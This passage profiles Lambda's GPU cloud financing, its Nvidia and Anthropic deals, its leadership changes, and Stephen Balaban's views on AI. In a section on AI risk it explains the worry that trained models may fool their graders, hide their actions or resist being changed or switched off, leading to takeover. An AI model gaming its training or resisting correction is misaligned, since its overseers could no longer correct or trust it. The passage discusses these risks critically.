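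The contract is with one customer at one site and averages $5.8 billion a year. That is nearly four times the revenue Lambda expected for all of 2026, which was just over $1.5 billion according to *AI算力资本战再升级!英伟达系“新云”Lambda拟融资30亿美元 为算力版图与IPO装填“弹药* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

### Nvidia as investor, supplier and customer

Nvidia is involved in most of these deals. According to Dina, it owns shares in Lambda, supplies all of its GPUs, rents many of them back, and signed the contract that the $917 million loan pays for. Nvidia will also lease the Texas data centre from Hut 8, and Lambda will pay Nvidia for access to it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic.

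Critics call such arrangements circular. Nvidia invests in a cloud company, which spends much of the money on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records a sale. If Nvidia then rents the chips back, the cloud company also records revenue and can borrow against it to buy more chips. Both companies appear to be growing quickly, although Nvidia's own money funded part of the demand. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, criticised this pattern, saying that companies disclose little about the terms and might pledge the same asset to several lenders. It also warned that a collapse in AI investment could disrupt credit markets as badly as the 2008 crisis did.

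Investors have mostly accepted the arrangement. Dina (2026), in *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO*, explains their view that a supplier may reasonably buy shares in its customers as long as the final demand is real. Dina thinks some of Lambda's demand is clearly real, citing Hudson River Trading, a financial trading firm that rents Nvidia chips from Lambda and can judge cost and reliability for itself.

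Balaban's case for Lambda also relies on demand from end users. In the Series E announcement he said that its data centres would power services "used by hundreds of millions of people every day". He was not responding to the charge of circularity, and his point only partly answers it. Heavy use shows that people want the services, but not that they will pay enough to cover the cost of the machines.

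The Nvidia leaseback could have made up a large part of Lambda's business in 2025. Its first part is worth $325 million a year, or 43% of the $760 million in annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) that Sacra estimates for the end of 2025. By September 2026 Lambda had $50 billion of signed orders still to deliver, and the whole $1.5 billion leaseback was only 3% of that.

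Most of Lambda's risk now lies in its contract with Anthropic. Lambda's undelivered orders rose from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September, according to *輝達投資雲端初創Lambda擬籌40億美元 估值145億美元*, an article on the Hong Kong financial site now財經. The Anthropic contract is worth $35 billion, which equals the increase and makes up 70% of the total. Because Anthropic has many customers, the contract is better evidence of outside demand than Nvidia renting its own chips. But it leaves Lambda heavily dependent on Anthropic's ability to pay for six years, and Anthropic had signed computing deals worth at least $135 billion in 2026 alone.

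Even if demand is real today, lenders would also be exposed if AI companies later needed fewer GPUs. Rental prices would drop, along with the resale value of the chips that secure the loans. Lenders would be seizing chips just when they were hardest to sell. Nvidia would be less able to help, because it would be losing sales while its shares in Lambda lost value.

### The planned listing

In September 2025, Sacra reported that Lambda had hired Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Citi for an initial public offering in 2026. The target is now 2027. Lambda's losses had narrowed by the time it hired the banks. Sacra estimates a net loss of about $175 million for the twelve months to June 2025, including about $24 million in the first half of 2025. Those estimates imply a loss of roughly $151 million in the second half of 2024.

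In August 2026 Lambda was discussing one more private funding round, of up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more, and several investors had proposed terms. Dina saw good reason to sell shares at this point, because the stock market can more easily value a company that does not owe too much against chips whose future price nobody knows.

The amounts grew within six weeks. On 6 October, PYMNTS's *Lambda Targets $14.5 Billion Valuation in Final Pre-IPO Round* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported a round of up to $4 billion at a pre-money valuation of $14.5 billion. The investment firms Blackstone and Coatue were leading the round, according to now財經. The Anthropic contract, signed between the two reports, probably explains much of the higher valuation.

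If Lambda raises the full $4 billion at a pre-money valuation of $14.5 billion, its post-money valuation will be $18.5 billion and the new investors will own about 21.6% of the company. An existing 10% stake would shrink to 7.8% but still be worth $1.45 billion. The pre-money valuation would be about two and a half times the $5.9 billion reported after the Series E, less than a year before.

According to the October reports, the round was still in progress, so its size and price could change. Hut 8 was also still building the Texas data centre for Lambda's largest contract. Investors who paid this price would be relying heavily on revenue that Lambda had not yet earned.

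## The 2026 change of role and his stated views on AI

On 5 May 2026, just under six months after the Series E, Lambda announced that Michel Combes would replace Balaban as chief executive and that Balaban would become chief technology officer. Michael Balaban took the new post of chief product officer. John Donovan, who had run AT&T's communications business, became chairman of the board. Investment Reports listed Stephen Balaban as chief technology officer in July, and news coverage up to November mentioned no later change.

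### The new leadership

Balaban now leads Lambda's technology strategy, architecture and what the company calls its product vision. His brother Michael turns that vision into services for developers and businesses, and their duties overlap somewhat. Combes is responsible for raising capital, adding data centres and building the internal systems that a much larger company needs. The main change is that Stephen is no longer ultimately responsible for finding the money to buy GPUs in advance.

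Combes has spent much of his career in telecommunications. Besides Sprint, he ran SoftBank International and the network equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent, and he was still chairman and chief executive of Brightspeed, an American broadband provider, when Lambda appointed him. Donovan had been AT&T's chief technology officer and later oversaw its move to a network controlled largely by software. Like Lambda, telephone companies spend billions on equipment and recover the money over years of customer payments. But GPUs face competition from faster models within a few years, while a buried cable can stay useful for decades.

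Lambda had already appointed two finance chiefs that winter. Heather Planishek took the job on 8 December 2025, according to Lambda (2025). She had joined Lambda's board in July and had been chief accounting officer at the software company Palantir when it went public. Charles Fisher, from the car-sharing company Turo, succeeded her on 19 February 2026. Lambda (2026) said Planishek had stepped in from the board to strengthen the finance operation and expand its staff. The December announcement did not describe her appointment as temporary, so the plan may have changed, but neither announcement mentions a disagreement.

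Lambda described the May appointments as part of a "planned leadership build" after the Series E. It had also recently hired Jerry Hunter, an early leader of AWS's infrastructure, to oversee delivering computing capacity, and David Connolly as chief legal officer. Bloomberg reported an overhaul meant to position the company for growth, and neither it nor Lambda gave another reason. Companies seldom publish unflattering reasons for replacing a chief executive, so Lambda's account alone is not conclusive. But the series of appointments fits that account, as does the stock market listing that Dina reports for 2027, since investors often want experienced managers running a company with such large debts.

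### "One person, one GPU"

Balaban compares Lambda's slogan, "One person, one GPU", with Apple's early dream of a computer for every person. He told Investment Reports that a GPU draws about a kilowatt, so giving everyone full-time use of one would require more than 300 gigawatts. He must have meant every American, because the United States has about 340 million people and a GPU for everyone on Earth would take more than 8,000 gigawatts. For comparison, the country uses a little under 500 gigawatts of electricity on average.

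Lambda aims to reach 3 gigawatts by 2030, about 1% of the power the slogan implies. Three gigawatts would power 3 million GPUs at a kilowatt each. To reach the target, Lambda would need eight or nine sites as large as the one planned for Anthropic in Texas.

People could also share GPUs, which would make the goal much cheaper. In May 2025 Balaban told TBPN, a daily technology talk show, that Lambda had spent around $100 million on software that divides a cluster of, say, 16,000 GPUs into small parts and rents them out for as little as fifteen minutes. If every American needed a GPU for one hour a day, spread evenly around the clock, about 14 gigawatts would be enough. Real demand would be less even, since most people are awake at the same time. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could also keep a GPU busy all night.

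Balaban considers construction on this scale normal for the American grid. He cited the spread of electrical appliances in the 1950s and of air conditioning as the Southwest filled up. He says the obstacle changes from year to year. In 2023 it was the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's limited capacity for an advanced packaging step that the H100 needed. By 2025 he thought there was plenty of generated electricity but too few finished buildings with the power connections and liquid cooling that new chips require. In July 2026 he still ranked the shortage of such buildings first, and added shortages of electricians and plumbers, long waits for generators, and memory makers' growing power to raise prices.

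He expects investors to finance this much as they finance power stations, because both bring in steady income. He thinks loans secured on particular equipment would lead in time to publicly traded bonds, each tied to one construction project. He told Investment Reports that Lambda would become a utility once computing was abundant. But many electricity utilities have a local monopoly and regulated prices, while a GPU cloud competes with others hundreds of miles away. If GPUs became as common as promised in the slogan, the rents that lenders rely on would probably also fall.

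### Choosing chips

As head of technology, Balaban has to judge how far Lambda should depend on Nvidia. He told TBPN that he saw "total and utter NVIDIA supremacy" among customers. His test for a rival chip is whether a customer can download any model from Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, run it, train it further, and come back to buy more. He thought Google and, to some extent, Amazon were closest to passing, though still far behind.

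He was also wary of chips built only for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Such a chip can be faster because its designers leave out everything a transformer does not need, but it loses much of its value if developers move to another type of network. Balaban mentioned Mamba, an alternative whose memory needs grow in proportion to the length of the text. In an ordinary transformer, he said, memory needs grow with the square of the length, so a text twice as long needs four times as much. He expected more experiments with alternatives and thought Nvidia would benefit because its chips can run many kinds of network.

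This is a reasonable case for buying Nvidia's chips, but relying on one supplier is still risky. When Investment Reports asked how Lambda copes with a supplier that also serves its competitors, Balaban mentioned the two companies' shared roots in machine learning research and said that an industry this large would always involve many parties. He did not say what Lambda would do if Nvidia favoured a competitor when chips were scarce.

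### Is AI different from earlier technologies?

In the same interview, Balaban gave his fullest published answer on the risks of AI. He said that every powerful technology does both good and harm, citing nuclear power, social media and the petrochemical industry. He said the harms "need to be taken care of", but that over time the benefits have outweighed them. As an example, he said that even the poorest tenth of Americans have refrigeration and electric light, which kings in the 1500s did not.

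The interviewer suggested that AI might be a different kind of thing, perhaps soon conscious. Balaban said he would "absolutely" still put it on the same level as earlier technologies, and that he had been having this conversation with people in the industry since 2013. He did not address consciousness but turned to economics, where, in a simple model, output depends on capital and labour. Some people argue that AI ends this division, with labour "totally subsumed into capital". Balaban replied that the evidence from economic growth and energy use counts heavily against claims that this time is different, and that people had said the same about the loom and the cotton gin.

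The history he relies on is real, but it applies to AI only if AI leaves people enough to do. The loom took over weaving but left design, repair, selling and thousands of other jobs to people. Because production needed both machines and workers, adding machines generally made workers more productive, and wages could rise. If software could do every job, a company could expand by buying computing power alone, and few workers could earn more than the cost of the software that replaced them. Two centuries of experience with machines that each did a few jobs is weak evidence about a machine that does nearly all of them, and people disagree about whether AI will become such a machine.

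Balaban attributes fear of new technology to a dislike of uncertainty. He cited research in which people preferred a small, known harm, such as a pinch, to something unknown. That dislike may well explain why such fears keep returning, but it does not show that they are mistaken. How much an unknown outcome should worry someone depends on how bad it could be and whether anyone could undo it.

The most serious worry about AI is that people might lose control of it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet, has publicly warned that AI may become far more capable than people and that nobody yet knows how to keep such systems under control. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has publicly warned that the risk of an AI takeover is substantial.

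Christiano has long warned that training could teach models to fool whoever or whatever grades them. Developers reward a model for a high score, which is not quite the same as rewarding it for helping people, and a model can sometimes raise its score by fooling the grader. A weak model that cheats is a nuisance its developers can correct, but one that could plan better than they can might hide what it was doing, or prevent them from changing it or switching it off.

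Investment Reports did not ask Balaban about loss of control, so he was not rejecting this argument, but his answers do not address it. Although a cotton gin could injure its operator and put people out of work, it could not work out how to stop someone from turning it off. Earlier technologies also spread slowly enough for governments to introduce safety rules after accidents, whereas people could not correct their mistakes after permanently losing control of AI. The historical record also cannot contain a catastrophe that ended civilisation, because nobody would be left to consult it.

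His argument from history gives some reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster, but it cannot show that the risk is small. To show that, Balaban would need to explain why developers will be able to detect and correct a model that games its training, or why such a model could not gain enough power to cause a disaster.

### Neural software

Balaban has proposed what he calls "neural software". He told TBPN that in the longer run a neural network could replace programs altogether, rather than write them as most people expect. For example, a user would ask a chatbot to behave like a spreadsheet, have it draw the rows and columns in plain text, and type in numbers. The model would work out what a spreadsheet should do next, without any spreadsheet code. Lambda's *Shaping the future of AI development* promotes a talk in which he presents the idea as software that can adapt and work with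 people.

He contrasted this with ordinary programs, which are so brittle that one missing semicolon can stop them from running. He said neural software could not really have a bug, only a misunderstanding or a bad instruction. That partly just renames the problem, since an accountant with a wrong total has the same problem whatever caused it. An ordinary spreadsheet can also be tested because it adds the same column the same way every time, whereas a model may do a thousand sums correctly and then get one wrong. A model would also use a great deal of computing for a sum that a pocket calculator can do. The idea suits tasks with no single right answer, such as planning a trip, better than accounts or payroll. It would also greatly increase demand for inference, which Lambda sells.

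Balaban predicted "a function that goes from cash into software" in the nearer future. A customer would pay for 500 versions of a program, a second AI model would test them all, and the customer would launch one of the best five. He thought this put any business that was "just software" at extreme risk. He considered Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, safer because its value lies in its brand and the years of data companies keep there. He said teenagers should still learn to code, since small teams of programmers would be able to do much more.

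This is hard to reconcile with what he said about the loom a year later, because a machine that turns money into finished software is a clear case of capital doing the work of labour, at least in one industry. Balaban replied to TBPN that AI would not solve the problem of building a lasting business, which would leave plenty for founders to do. He did not explain why AI would be able to program but not to build a lasting business.

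In May 2025, Balaban said that AI could write a simple program in one file. He would ask ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for a single page of code and paste it in, though he said he might be behind on newer tools. AI could not yet work through an entire codebase (all the files of a large program) and fix the subtle errors that its own changes introduced. He was very confident that it would "in just a couple of years", or by about May 2027.

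With some months still to go, the forecast looks largely right. Coding agents can now work on whole codebases, changing many files at once, running a program's tests and correcting errors that their own changes caused. Balaban found this ability missing in 2025. However, tests catch only some errors, and someone still has to decide what a new product should do, so turning money into software still requires people to direct the work.

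Balaban used the forecast to argue that Lambda would find a customer for every GPU it installed. He dismissed talk of a bubble, recalling that people in the field had suspected one in 2013, when Mark Zuckerberg came to the NeurIPS conference and hired the researcher Yann LeCun. Those doubters were wrong about the technology, but companies that borrow heavily to build for a successful technology can still fail, as many did in railways and telecoms.

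### Open models and regulation

Balaban does not appear to have published his own views on laws governing AI models or on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Lambda, however, was one of more than 270 companies and organisations that had signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) by early August. The letter, dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It conceded that developers cannot control a model's weights after releasing them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find the flaws in an open model than in a closed one.

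According to Anthropic, the letter followed reports that some American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The programmer Simon Willison, who gives a short account of the letter in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), also read it as an argument against government limits. Neither Anthropic nor Balaban is on the list of signatories, although Anthropic said it had never called for such a ban. Lambda signed as a company nearly three months after Balaban stopped being its chief executive, so the letter does not establish his views.

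Neither he nor Lambda is among the 228 listed signatories of an earlier *Open Letter*, which asked California's governor to veto SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of large AI models. We can infer little from this, because opponents of the bill had no obligation to sign. His 2015 call for a public face dataset was about training data, and his objections to Google's rules for Glass were about a company's control of its own product.

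His comments on regulation have concerned electricity. He told TBPN that some states require companies that build a power station beside a data centre to connect the station to the public grid, and he hoped that the Trump administration would remove such obstacles and "let people build".
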